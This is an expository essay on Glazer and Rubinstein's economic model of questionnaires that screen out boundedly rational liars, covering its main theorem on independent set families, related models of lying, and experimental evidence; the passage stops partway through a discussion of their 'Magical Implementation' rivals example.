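# Glazer and Rubinstein's "Complex Questionnaires": how a test can screen out liars

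## The model: a designer who cannot check answers and a liar who sees only patterns

Many decisions depend on facts that only the applicant knows. An insurer wants to know about an applicant's habits and a graduate school about a candidate's interests, but applicants want to be accepted whatever the truth is. In *Complex Questionnaires*, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2014) study the case where the decision maker cannot check any of the answers. They show that the decision maker can still turn away most liars by choosing the right questions, if the liars' reasoning is limited in a particular way.

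Economists had mostly studied two other remedies, one of which is hard evidence. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who proves that she owns a house by showing a deed with her name on it, which nobody without a house can do. But in the class of problems the paper analyses, the decision-maker cannot separate a truthful applicant who has no evidence from less deserving applicants who also have none, whatever he promises in advance.

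The other remedy is incentives. The decision-maker rewards or penalises people according to what they report, and tries to make telling the truth their best choice. Economists call this condition incentive compatibility. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) illustrates a limit of this approach with the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and each knows only their own value for it. Both name a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Erika gains by overstating her value and Peter by understating his. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then even in the best outcome they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4, so they miss every smaller gain. No voluntary scheme would capture all the gains.

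Both remedies are still in use, sometimes together. *Brave New Data* (2026) models an employer who pays an expert a wage that depends on both the beliefs she reports and the hard evidence she then finds.

Glazer and Rubinstein argue that these tools are often too expensive or ineffective. Incentives work poorly when the designer can offer only acceptance. Everyone wants it, qualified or not, so any response that wins it for a qualified person is just as attractive to an unqualified one. Their third tool, the choice of questions, works only on people of bounded rationality, meaning people who reason by some limited procedure instead of always finding the best course of action. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, Rubinstein (2021) insists that theorists specify this procedure. If a theorist has people fall short of rationality without saying how they reason, the result is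 "a bad model rather than a model of bounded rationality". Most of the 2014 model's setup therefore specifies exactly what a liar notices and what he does next.

### Profiles, questions and responses

The designer writes the questionnaire and decides whom to accept. The respondent fills it in. Each respondent has a profile, which is the full set of relevant private facts about him, and Ω is the finite set of all possible profiles. The designer wants to accept respondents whose profiles lie in a set A and reject everyone else. The set A contains n of the profiles in Ω, but not all of them.

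Every question has the form "is your profile in q?", where q is some set of profiles. For example, in "Are you interested in law?", q is the set of all profiles that include an interest in law. A questionnaire Q is a collection of questions, and a response is a yes or no answer to each one. With L questions there are 2^L possible responses, including some that no honest person would give because the answers contradict one another.

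A questionnaire identifies A if no honest respondent with a profile outside A gives the same response as an honest respondent with a profile in A. The designer can then accept a response if and only if an honest respondent with a profile in A would give it. This policy would make no mistakes if everyone were honest.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume there are two types of respondent. An honest respondent automatically tells the truth, while a liar ignores his true profile and tries to give an accepted response. The liar does not know which responses are accepted, but he can detect certain patterns in them, which they call regularities. A regularity of rank d is a rule, true of all accepted responses, by which the answers to at most d questions determine the answer to another question.

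A regularity of rank 0 has no other answer as a premise, as in "in all accepted responses, the answer to question 1 is no". A regularity of rank 1 has one premise, as in "if the answer to question 1 is no, the answer to question 3 is yes". A regularity of rank 2 may have two, as in "if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both no, the answer to question 3 is yes". A liar of rank d sees every regularity up to rank d and none of higher rank.

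The liar discards every response that breaks a regularity he sees and picks at random among the rest. His success probability, α_d(Q, A), is therefore the number of accepted responses divided by the number of responses that fit every regularity he sees. Accepted responses always fit, so this ratio is never zero. It never falls as d rises, because a more able liar discards at least as many responses. β_d(A) is the lowest success probability of a rank-d liar across all questionnaires that identify A.

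The designer has two goals, and the first takes strict priority. He must judge every honest respondent correctly, so he considers only questionnaires that identify A, even if turning away one honest, qualified respondent would block any number of liars. Among the questionnaires that identify A, he looks for the one that gives a liar the smallest chance of success.

This departs from standard practice, as Glazer and Rubinstein point out. An economist would normally start from how common each type of respondent is and maximise the designer's expected payoff. The model does not specify how common liars are, so a liar's probability of success does not determine how many of the people accepted are liars. If 100 honest, qualified people and 900 liars apply, and each liar has a one-in-three chance of success, the designer admits the 100 and, on average, 300 liars.

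### Scholars and books

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, a designer is looking for scholars interested in at least two of three fields: law, economics and history. A profile records whether a scholar is interested in each field, so there are eight profiles. Four of them are in A: the one with all three interests and the three with exactly two.

The obvious questionnaire asks directly, in separate questions, whether the respondent is interested in law, economics and history. The accepted responses are three yeses, or two yeses and one no in any order.

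A rank-0 liar finds no question with a fixed answer, because for each field some accepted scholars say yes and some say no. All eight responses look possible to him, and four of them are accepted, so his chance of passing is 1/2. A rank-1 liar notices that any accepted scholar who says no to one field says yes to each of the other two. This gives six rules, two for each field, and only the four accepted responses satisfy all six, so he passes with certainty.

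Now the designer asks about books instead:

1. Are you familiar with *Sex and Reason*?
2. Are you familiar with *The Book Club Murder*?
3. Are you familiar with *Which Road to the Past?*

The first book is by Richard Posner, a leading figure in law and economics. The second is by Lawrence Friedman, whose work combines law and history, and the third is by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that a scholar knows each book if and only if he is interested in both of the fields it covers. A scholar interested in all three fields therefore answers yes three times, and one interested in exactly two answers yes once, to the book that covers both. Everyone else answers no to all three questions.

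So the accepted responses are those with three yeses or a single yes, and this is enough to defeat the rank-1 liar because no single answer determines another. If the answer for the first book is yes, the other two are either both yes or both no. If it is no, exactly one of the other two is yes, and it can be either one. The liar is back to choosing among all eight responses, and his chance of being accepted falls from certainty to 1/2.

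Three out of four liars who fail have contradicted themselves. The designer rejects four responses, and only one of them, three noes, is what an honest unqualified scholar would say. The other three have exactly two yeses, which nobody could honestly give. For example, a scholar who knows both the law-and-economics book and the law-and-history book is interested in all three fields, so he must also know the third book.

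The books are useless against a rank-2 liar. Any two answers determine the third, which must be yes if the two match and no if they differ, so he sees the whole rule and is certain to pass.

The designer could also use the "one-click questionnaire", which has a separate question for every profile, such as "are you interested in law and economics but not history?" An accepted response says yes exactly once, to one of the four profiles in A. A rank-0 liar learns to say no to the four unwanted profiles and guesses on the rest, which gives him a 4 in 16 chance of being accepted. A rank-1 liar also learns that one yes rules out any other. That leaves him with the four accepted responses and the response that says no throughout, so his chance rises to 4/5. A second premise does not help him, because two noes among the four wanted profiles still leave two candidates for the yes.

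| Questionnaire | Rank-0 liar | Rank-1 liar | Rank-2 liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields, asked directly | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three books | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One question per profile | 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The best questionnaire in this table depends on the liar's rank. The books questionnaire is the best of the three against rank 1, but the one-click questionnaire does better than it against both of the other ranks. Other designs are also possible. With four profiles in A, a cleverer one reduces the rank-1 liar's chance of success to 1/3, which is the value of β_1(A). The main theorem concerns how far β_d(A) falls when A is large.

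The example makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because it stipulates who knows which book. Without that stipulation, a scholar who cares about law and economics but has never come across Posner's book would honestly answer no three times, and the designer would reject him. With real books this would happen often, and the designer would fail at his first priority in order to do better at his second.

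### What the liar does not know

The results depend on what the liar cannot do. Glazer and Rubinstein spend a full section of their thirteen-page paper defending their assumptions about this, though they concede at the outset that other assumptions would also have led to interesting results.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the liar can see only regularities in the accepted responses, not the responses themselves. They argue that people often know things this way. Someone who follows *Econometrica*, where the paper appeared, can tell that all its articles contain formal models, yet may be unable to cite one of them. They also compare the liar to someone looking at a picture of an orchard at harvest time. A careless observer sees green, a better one sees trees, and a very sharp one sees that a person with a ladder stands next to every tree with fruit on it, but none of them could draw any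 part of the picture afterwards.

The same idea supports the assumption that a liar cannot copy. Suppose you want to sneak into a party. At rank 0 you notice that all the guests are in military uniform, so you do not wear a business suit. At rank 1 you also notice that everyone in a white uniform wears a navy emblem, so you do not wear a white uniform without one. You still do not know which full combination of uniform, emblem and insignia will get you in, and you cannot reproduce any one guest's whole outfit. Glazer and Rubinstein add that a liar may have heard about the file of accepted responses only from people who have seen it.

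This defence is convincing in some settings and weak in others. A candidate could pass any questionnaire in the model by copying a single leaked successful response. Rubinstein later summarised the 2014 paper by saying that the candidate "has access to the data" on successful responses and tries to make sense of it. That is harder to reconcile with an inability to copy, because a candidate who has the data could copy a successful response without understanding it.

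Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the liar sees patterns among accepted responses but not among rejected ones, because people notice who got the job and rarely notice who did not. They also assume that he never learns that some feature is enough for acceptance, because it is easier to observe that all admitted students are male than that all male applicants were admitted.

The liar also notices only patterns that hold without exception. Glazer and Rubinstein grant that he might instead notice statistical tendencies, for example that 80% of accepted respondents who said yes to one question said yes to another. How much this matters depends on the questionnaire. Suppose that the four kinds of qualified scholar are equally common. In the book questionnaire, a yes to one book leaves the probability of a yes to each of the others at one half, so tendencies between pairs of answers don't help him.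 In the one-click questionnaire, each wanted profile gets a yes a quarter of the time. A rank-0 liar who noticed this and said yes to each of the four with probability 1/4 would give exactly one yes about 42% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The model depends most on the assumption that the liar cannot work out from the questions which profiles the designer wants. He sees the questionnaire as a list of boxes with patterns in them and does not think about what the boxes mean, so he can contradict himself without knowing it. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a liar who could make the inference would probably work out A and then answer as if he had one of the profiles in it. They reply that a designer can sometimes hide what he is looking for, depending on the language available to him. He would reveal his aim by asking "Are you interested in both economics and law?",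 but he could seek the same fact without revealing it by asking "Are you familiar with *Sex and Reason*?" This works against a liar who has never heard of Posner, the book's author, but not against one who has or who can look him up.

Uniform guessing has a simpler justification. Glazer and Rubinstein suppose that the liar learns only that certain responses are not acceptable. He doesn't learn how many responses are accepted, or how often a given answer occurs among them. As far as he knows, the accepted responses could be any non-empty subset of those he has not ruled out. If he starts with no reason to favour one response over another, all the remaining responses look equally good to him.

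"Complex Questionnaires" defends all its assumptions except honesty, which the designer does nothing to encourage. A qualified respondent has no reason to lie, since the truth guarantees his acceptance. An unqualified respondent who tells the truth is certain to be rejected, while a lie gives him some chance of acceptance and carries no penalty in this model. He therefore does better to lie, however small the chance. A good questionnaire makes most lies fail but gives an unqualified person no reason to be truthful, unlike the incentive schemes that economists usually design.

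All of this protection comes from the liar's limits. If he were fully aware of the accepted responses, Glazer and Rubinstein write, he would always choose one of them and the designer "would be helpless". In the scholars example, which has three questions about books, the designer is already helpless against a liar who can hold two answers in mind at once.

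## The main theorem: why a liar's chance of guessing right collapses

With only four kinds of qualified scholar, even the best questionnaire lets a rank-1 liar through one time in three. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed rank d, the liar's chance, β_d(A), goes to zero "double exponentially" as n, the number of accepted profiles, grows. This happens because the number of questions that reveal nothing to the liar can grow exponentially with n, and each of those questions halves his chance.

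### What β_d depends on

β_d depends on d and n, but not on how many profiles the designer rejects. To see this, take any questionnaire that identifies A, and any profile b outside A. Wherever b would honestly answer yes, flip the question, so that "are you interested in law?" becomes "are you uninterested in law?" Flipping swaps yes and no in everybody's answers, which makes the liar's task neither easier nor harder. Now b answers no throughout, and every accepted respondent says yes at least once, because otherwise he would give the same response as b.

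The designer can then narrow each question so that it covers only accepted profiles. The accepted responses don't change, so the liar sees the same regularities and has the same chance of guessing right. Everyone whose profile is outside A now answers no to every question, however many such profiles there are.

A liar of rank n−1 or higher always succeeds against a questionnaire with n accepted responses. One question is enough to tell two accepted responses apart, and each further accepted response requires at most one more. So at most n−1 questions tell all the accepted responses apart, and the answers to those questions determine every other answer in an accepted response. A liar who can handle n−1 premises sees all the rules linking those answers to the others. He also sees which combinations of answers to the n−1 questions never occur, because if a combination never occurs, all but one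 of its answers imply the opposite of the remaining one. Only the accepted responses satisfy all these rules, so he gives one of them.

For a similar reason, a questionnaire with d+1 or fewer questions is useless against a rank-d liar, however large n is. He can see every combination of answers that no accepted respondent gives.

The one-click questionnaire shows that the limit of n−1 is exact. In the scholars example, the only wrong response left open to a rank-1 liar was to answer no to every question. To rule that out, he would need the rule "if the answers about these n−1 accepted profiles are no, the answer about the last is yes", which has n−1 premises. A liar of any rank from 1 to n−2 therefore chooses among the n accepted responses and one wrong one, so his chance of guessing right is n/(n+1). For n = 3 this is 3/4, which Glazer and Rubinstein prove is the best the designer can do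 against rank 1. For n = 100 it is about 99%, so this questionnaire gives the designer very little protection in practice.

### Questions without patterns

The book questionnaire worked better than the direct questions because no single answer determined another. The proof generalises this using an idea from combinatorics. A collection of subsets of A is k-independent if, for any k of the subsets, each combination of "in" and "out" holds for some member of A. When k = 2, this means that for any two of the subsets, some accepted profile is in both, some only in the first, some only in the second, and some in neither.

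Suppose the designer has a (d+1)-independent collection of subsets and asks, for each subset, whether the respondent's profile is in it. For any answers to any d of the questions, and any further question, some accepted respondents who give those answers say yes to the further question and some say no. No rule with d or fewer premises is therefore true, so all 2^|Q| responses look possible to a rank-d liar, where |Q| is the number of questions. At most n of them are accepted, so α_d(Q, A) ≤ n/2^|Q|.

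The questionnaire must also identify A. Everyone outside A answers no to every question, because each question asks about a subset of the accepted profiles. Identification fails if some accepted profile is in none of the subsets, since a qualified respondent with that profile also answers no throughout. But if 2^|Q| is greater than n, there is at least one response that no accepted respondent gives. The designer picks one such response and flips every question that has a yes in it, so that the question asks about the other accepted profiles instead. The unused response becomes "all no", and now only unqualified people give it. Flipping does not affect independence, since it only relabels "in" and "out".

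The last step is to show that large independent collections exist. Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer proved in 1973 that, for any fixed k, the largest k-independent collection grows exponentially with n. Alon's *Probabilistic Methods in Extremal Finite Set Theory* gives a short version of their argument, which builds the questions by tossing coins.

Draw m subsets of A at random, with a fair coin deciding, separately for each subset and each profile, whether the profile is in it. Now pick k of the subsets and one combination of "in" and "out". A given profile matches the combination with probability 2^−k, so all n profiles miss it with probability (1−2^−k)^n. There are C(m,k) ways to pick k subsets out of m, and 2^k combinations for each. The probability that any combination is missing anywhere is therefore at most

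C(m,k) · 2^k · (1−2^−k)^n.

If this number is below 1, at least one possible draw has nothing missing and is therefore a k-independent collection of m subsets. The designer sets k = d+1 against a rank-d liar.

The last factor shrinks exponentially as n grows, while C(m,k) grows only like a power of m, so m can grow exponentially with n before the product reaches 1. Alon derives a collection of at least about e^(n/(k·2^k)) subsets. Substituting that number for |Q| in n/2^|Q| gives the double exponential fall.

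The proof shows that a good questionnaire exists without constructing one, but a designer could use the same method to find one. Suppose he has 30 accepted profiles, faces rank-1 liars and wants 20 questions. The expression above is about 0.14, so a randomly drawn questionnaire works at least 86% of the time, and he can check it and draw another if it fails. A liar then has at most a 30 in 2^20 chance of guessing right, or about 1 in 35,000. The designer does not need the best possible questionnaire, and Glazer and Rubinstein point out that many different sequences of questionnaires make the liar's chance approach zero.

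### The numbers against a rank-1 liar

For pairs of questions, the maximum size of an independent collection is exactly C(n−1, ⌊n/2⌋−1), where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n, rounded down. Alon, Sivashankar and Zhu (2024), in *Maximum Shattering*, take this formula from Kleitman and Spencer, though several others found it independently at around the same time.

When n is even, one collection of the maximum size consists of every subset of size n/2 that contains a particular accepted profile. Any two of these subsets share that profile. Each has a member that the other lacks, because they are different but equally large. Together they cover at most n−1 profiles, so at least one profile is in neither. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) show in *Structures and Lower Bounds for Binary Covering Arrays* that every collection of the maximum size is the same as this one, up to relabelling the profiles and flipping questions.

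For n = 4 the construction gives three questions, which are the three books, and the fixed profile is the scholar interested in all three fields. Glazer and Rubinstein's worked examples stop at four profiles. The table's results for six and eight are calculations by the same method, not figures from their paper.

| Accepted profiles | Questions | Rank-1 liar's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1/2 |
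| 6 | 10 | 6/1,024, or about 0.6% |
| 8 | 35 | 8/2^35, or 1 in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) |

The designer can lower these chances slightly. With four profiles, the designer can keep the three book questions and add four more, each asking about a single accepted profile. If the liar says yes to one of the new questions, that answer determines all the others, and he gives one of the four accepted responses. If he says no to all four, he sees nothing that fixes his answers to the book questions, so eight more responses look possible. All eight are wrong, because every qualified scholar says yes to one of the new questions. The liar is therefore choosing among twelve responses, four of which are accepted, so his chance is 1/3.

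No questionnaire does better at n = 4. If a question and its negation count as the same question, every useful question picks out either one of the four profiles or two of them. There are only four questions of the first kind and three of the second, so a rank-1 liar never faces more than 4 + 2^3 = 12 candidates. Adding six single-profile questions to the ten-question test for n = 6 helps much less, lowering the liar's chance from 6/1,024 to 6/1,030.

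Extra questions can also help the liar. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with four accepted profiles, a, b, c and d, and three questions: "are you a or b?", "are you c?" and "are you d?" Every accepted response has exactly one yes. A rank-1 liar can narrow the possibilities to those three responses and the one with no yes at all, so his chance is 3/4. Adding the question "are you a?" separates a from b, which the designer doesn't need to do because he wants to accept both. There are now four accepted responses and still only one wrong response that looks possible to the liar, so his chance rises to 4/5.

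Since β_d depends only on n, a designer who has too few accepted profiles can, in theory, create more. Suppose he also records whether each scholar plays chess, which has nothing to do with the decision. If some qualified scholars of every kind play and others do not, the number of accepted profiles rises from four to eight, and the best rank-1 chance falls from one in three to less than one in four billion.

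One reason to be suspicious of the numbers is that the model lets the designer ask about any set of profiles. Each of the 35 questions covers four of the eight profiles. One might cover chess players with all three interests, chess players interested only in law and history, and two kinds of scholar who do not play. It is hard to think of a book that exactly those people have read. If the designer has to list the profiles in the question, he tells the liar a good deal about what he is looking for, which the model assumes the liar cannot work out.

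### One more premise

The ten-question test that limits a rank-1 liar's chance of guessing right to 0.6% does not stop a rank-2 liar at all. Each question covers three of the six accepted profiles, labeled a to f, so a yes points to that trio and a no points to the other three. A response to the whole test therefore picks one trio from each of ten pairs of opposite trios.

If three of the picked trios have no profile in common, no accepted respondent gives those three answers together. Any accepted respondent who gives two of them therefore gives the opposite answer to the third question. A rank-2 liar notices this and discards any response that contains all three.

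Every response picks two trios that share exactly one profile. Any two picked trios share at least one, since they are not opposites. If they share two, as abc and abd do, the response must also pick one of the opposite trios adf and bce. The trio adf shares only a with abc, and bce shares only b with abd.

Call the single shared profile p. A surviving response must also pick every trio that contains p. Otherwise it would pick the opposite trio, which lacks p, and three picked trios would have no profile in common. So every answer matches what an honest respondent with profile p would give. The only surviving responses are therefore the six accepted ones, and the liar is certain to pass. A slightly longer argument of the same kind shows that the 35-question test also fails, so one more premise raises the liar's chance of passing from 1 in 4.3 billion to certainty.

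To stop this liar, the designer needs a 3-independent collection, which requires more accepted profiles. Software testers study the same objects, which they call covering arrays. They want a small set of test runs in which every combination of values for any few settings occurs at least once. The accepted profiles correspond to the test runs, and the questions to the settings. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) collects the known sizes, which apply directly to questionnaires.

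Twelve accepted profiles are enough for eleven questions that show a rank-2 liar no pattern, so his chance of guessing right is 12/2^11. Against a rank-3 liar, twenty-four profiles are enough for twelve questions, and his chance is 24/2^12. Both equal 6/1,024, the same chance a rank-1 liar had with six profiles and ten questions. In these cases, the designer needs twice as many accepted profiles for each extra premise to keep the same protection. The survey left open whether this doubling continues. For thirteen questions against rank 4, Lawrence and colleagues could only place the number of profiles between 48 and 64.

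The number of accepted profiles needed must at least double each time d rises by one. For any question in a (d+1)-independent collection, the accepted respondents who say yes must include every combination of answers to any d of the remaining questions, and so must those who say no. Each group must therefore be large enough to hide all patterns from a liar one rank lower. Regardless of the number of questions, the construction needs n ≥ 2^(d+1), because d+1 questions have that many combinations of answers and each needs a different accepted profile. With exactly that many profiles, a designer can ask only d+2 questions without showing a pattern, and the liar's chance is 1/2.

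For a questionnaire of fixed length, the demand looks like this:

| Liar's rank | Profiles that suffice for 20 questions, by the random argument | Smallest number that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | 69 | between 15 and 18 |
| 9 | about 19,500 | at least 1,792 |

The random argument overstates the number of profiles needed, by a factor of three at rank 1. The last column follows from results that Lawrence and colleagues collect. For example, twelve questions need seven profiles at rank 1, and doubling that eight times gives 1,792.

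These figures are for questionnaires that show the liar no pattern. A questionnaire that shows him some harmless patterns can do slightly better, as the seven-question test for n = 4 did. When n is between d+2 and 2^(d+1), the theorem's construction cannot be used. The one-click questionnaire still lowers the liar's chance, but only to n/(n+1).

The theorem therefore holds for a fixed d and a growing n, and Glazer and Rubinstein note that it can fail if d, the liar's rank, grows too. A designer can't observe this rank and has to guess it. If he guesses too high, he still stops the weaker liars, because a questionnaire with no rank-2 patterns has no rank-1 patterns either, but each added rank at least doubles the number of accepted profiles he needs. If he guesses one rank too low, his questionnaire may not stop any liars.

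## Other models of lying, and what experiments show

A designer who has to guess a liar's rank would like to know how people actually lie. In the 2014 model, liars guess by spotting patterns. Other economists, and Glazer and Rubinstein in 2012, described liars who behave quite differently.

### Making a story consistent

Morton Kamien and Eitan Zemel's *Tangled Webs* (1990) is an early attempt to model why it is hard to lie well. A truthful person's answers fit together because facts cannot contradict one another, but a liar has to find false answers that do the same. If he says he spent Monday in Paris, he cannot also claim to have signed for a parcel in London that afternoon.

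Kamien and Zemel treated this search as a well-known problem in computer science, Boolean satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether any choice of "true" and "false" for a set of statements makes a given formula about them true. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) explain in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* that Kamien and Zemel were reinterpreting Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly settles every case. Such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

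A particular lie may still be easy to tell, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions allow only 1,024 responses, so a liar who knows all the constraints can have a computer check every response in an instant. Even a large problem is easy if each constraint links only two answers, because a simple method then quickly finds a consistent story if one exists. Many lies are also connected to few other facts. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, an essay on how facts constrain one another, concedes that "not all lies spin out of control".

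Kamien and Zemel's liar knows every constraint but may be unable to satisfy them all. The 2014 liar has almost the opposite problem, because he effortlessly satisfies every constraint he sees but doesn't see all of them. Assuming he can do this credits him with considerable ability, since at rank 2 his rules can link three answers each, and satisfying a list of such rules is in general an NP-complete problem.

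### Lies that start from the truth

Glazer and Rubinstein's 2012 paper opens with a customer at a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess explained that only people meeting a friend inside could still get in. The customer learned from this which lie would work and said that a friend was inside.

In the 2012 model, the designer publishes a codex, a list of if-then rules that a respondent's answers must satisfy. The rules have the same form as the regularities in the 2014 model, but everyone can read them. If the respondent's true profile satisfies the codex, he tells the truth. Otherwise he finds a rule that his true profile breaks, changes the answer that the rule requires him to change, and checks whether the new profile satisfies the codex. If it doesn't, he goes back to his true profile and tries another broken rule. He may also make several such changes at once, provided that none of them undoes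 the "if" part of a rule he is following. When he has nothing left to try, he tells the truth.

How well a liar does depends on how the designer words the codex. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the designer asks people whether their attitude to each of three scenarios is positive or negative, and wants to accept those whose attitude is the same for all three. If he announces that the second and third answers must match the first, anyone with mixed attitudes changes the later answers to match, and everybody passes.

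He could instead announce that the second answer must match the first and the third must match the second. A person whose true attitudes are positive, negative, negative breaks only the first condition. When he changes his second answer to positive, his third no longer matches it, so he fails. A person whose attitudes are negative, positive, positive fails in the same way, but the other four kinds of inconsistent person still pass.

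A third codex stops all six. Arrange the scenarios in a circle. If your answers to two successive scenarios differ, your answer to the next one round must match the later of the two. Writing + for positive and − for negative, the person with +−− has different answers to the third and first scenarios, so his second answer must match his first. He changes it and gets ++−, which also breaks a rule. The full set of required changes is:

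+−− → ++− → −+− → −++ → −−+ → +−+ → +−−

Glazer and Rubinstein describe a "circle of lies", in which each inconsistent person ends up imitating another inconsistent person, whom the codex also rejects. A more persistent liar could treat each new profile as if it were the truth and try again, but he would only move from one rejected profile to another.

Glazer and Rubinstein also work out when a designer can build such a trap. They call a set of profiles truthfully implementable if some codex lets everyone in the set pass by telling the truth and stops everyone else from passing. Two rejected profiles belong to the same group if you can get from one to the other by changing one answer at a time without ever reaching an accepted profile. The set is truthfully implementable if and only if every group contains a cycle.

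If a group has a cycle, the designer writes rules that keep the people on it moving around it and send everyone else in the group towards it. If a group has no cycle, a chain of required changes cannot stay inside it forever. The chain also cannot double back, because the model forbids rules that make conflicting demands on the same person. So the rules must send somebody in the group to an accepted profile.

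For example, suppose a designer presents a dilemma with three possible solutions and wants to accept people who consider exactly one of them appropriate. Someone who rejects all three is in a group of his own, since changing any one of his answers produces an accepted profile. He can therefore learn how to pass from any rule that excludes him.

Sometimes the designer has to set a stricter requirement than the one he cares about. Suppose he is looking for people who agree with him on at least two of five issues. The rejected profiles are "no agreement" and its five neighbours, which contain no cycle. He can solve this problem by requiring agreement on three issues, with rules that lead a person who agrees on exactly two to claim one more. People who agree on fewer than two also exaggerate by one, but still fall short of three. This solution requires some qualified people to lie, which the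 designer in the 2014 model would never accept.

The size of the accepted set also has opposite effects in the two models. In the 2012 model, a small set is easy to protect because it leaves many rejected profiles among which to trap liars. If profiles consist of ten yes-or-no facts and the designer accepts only five profiles, some codex stops every liar in that model. In the 2014 model, no questionnaire for those five profiles gives any protection against a liar of rank 4.

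### Testing the codex on game theory students

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the 2012 model in a web experiment. The subjects came from more than 30 countries and had all taken a course in game theory. They first said whether they usually went to bed before or after midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether their birthday fell on an odd or even day of the month.

In the experiment in Glazer and Rubinstein's "Complex Questionnaires", participants answered three questions about themselves and then saw six rules for entering a lottery with a $100 prize. One rule was that anyone who goes to bed before midnight and prefers chocolate cake must have been born on an even day. The instructions asked participants to assume that they very much wanted to enter and that nobody could check their answers, and then to answer the same three questions again. Only two of the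 eight possible responses satisfied all six rules. Glazer and Rubinstein repeated the experiment with two other sets of rules that the same two responses satisfied.

| Subject's stated profile | First codex | Second codex | Third codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already passes | 80% of 104 | 88% of 52 | 81% of 26 |
| Fails, but the rules lead to a passing response | 54% of 180 | 63% of 123 | no such profiles |
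| Fails, and the rules lead to no passing response | 36% of 261 | 45% of 65 | 34% of 100 |

The percentages show the share of subjects who gave a passing response. Under the first codex, successful subjects took a median of 125 seconds in the top row, 157 in the middle row and 317 in the bottom row.

The high success rate in the top row is weak evidence, because most of these people only had to repeat the truth. The gap between the other two rows is better evidence, since both groups had to lie to pass and faced the same rules. The size of the lie they needed does not seem to explain the gap. Under the first codex, some people in the bottom row could have passed by changing a single answer, but no rule led them to change it. They succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as the others in that row.

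The evidence is weaker that people follow the particular route the rules suggest. Under the first codex, 68% of the successful subjects in the middle row chose the passing response the rules led them to, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between the two passing responses at random. But the reported figures imply that the excess over 50% came entirely from subjects whom the rules led to one of the two responses. Of the 25 successful subjects whom the rules led to the other, 12 chose it and 13 chose the response that reversed all three of their true answers.

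Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that the first response was popular because two of the rules pointed to it, and they designed the second codex partly to test this. With that codex, 65% of successful subjects in the middle row followed the rules. But for two of the four profiles in that row, the response the rules suggested was also by far the smaller lie.

The third codex was a circle of lies, so according to the model nobody in the bottom row should have passed, but a third of them did. Under the first codex, about 300 people gave false answers after their true ones had failed, and 63% of them passed, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Publishing the rules therefore gives a designer little protection against people who, like these, have some training in strategic reasoning and several minutes to answer.

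Some of the failures may also reflect reluctance to lie. Under the first codex, 29% of people in the middle row gave their true answers and failed, although the rules led them to a lie that would have worked. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes aversion to lying as well documented. In the *Honest Lies* experiment, participants predicted die rolls and then reported the outcomes themselves, so they could profit by skewing their predictions and misreporting the rolls. Almost all (95%) gave up some money to look honest, but only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. This gives some support to the 2014 paper's assumption that some respondents simply tell the truth.

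Whether an answer counts as a lie also matters. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* compares procedures in which people make factual claims with strategically identical ones in which they choose between neutral labels. Nobody can lie by choosing a neutral label, so aversion to lying no longer helps the designer. It still helps in the book questionnaire, because falsely claiming to know a book is a lie.

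None of this tests the 2014 model directly. The subjects could read the rules instead of having to detect them, and "Complex Questionnaires" reports no experiment. But the results do bear on the model's assumption that a liar will "fully abandon his true profile", which makes his chance of success the same whatever that profile is. In the web experiment, a liar's chance of success depended heavily on his true profile.

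This could make a large difference to the designer. In the book questionnaire, an unqualified scholar who starts from his three honest noes and claims to know one book is certain to pass, while a rank-1 liar who guesses passes only half the time. The ten-question test for six accepted profiles is harder to pass this way. An unqualified person would honestly answer no to every question, and every accepted response contains at least four yeses, so changing one answer to yes always fails.

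Police interviewers often ask a suspect to describe the same event several times, because an invented detail may be harder to remember than a real one. Neither the 2012 nor the 2014 model includes memory, and a liar who fills in a written questionnaire once needs little of it.

### Comparing two rivals

Sometimes the designer can hear from two people who both know the truth and want opposite decisions. Glazer and Rubinstein's *Magical Implementation* (2024) gives the example of two exam invigilators who overhear someone whisper a message to a student. One exam question asks for the solution of α + 1 = 4. The invigilator who dislikes the student says the message was "α = 3". The other, who likes him, says it was only a suggestion to solve α + 1 = 4 first.

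Neither invigilator has seen the exam. If the message was the equation, the hostile one could have solved it and reported the answer instead, but if the message was "α = 3", the friendly one could hardly have guessed which equation was on the paper. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore believe the friendly one.

Glazer and Rubinstein then show how a designer can create such an asymmetry on purpose. Their smallest example has four possible states of the world. Rival 1 deserves a prize in states 1 and 2, and Rival 2 deserves it in states 3 and 4. Both know the true state, but neither knows which states favour him. The designer gives each rival a list of pairs of states and tells him, truthfully, that he deserves the prize if the true state appears in at least two pairs on his list. Rival 1's list is {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4}, and Rival 2's is {1,4}, {2,3}, {3,4}.

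Each rival looks up the true state. If it appears twice, he reports it. If it appears once, he tries the state paired with it, finds that that state appears twice, and claims that one instead.

| True state | Rival 1 claims | Rival 2 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

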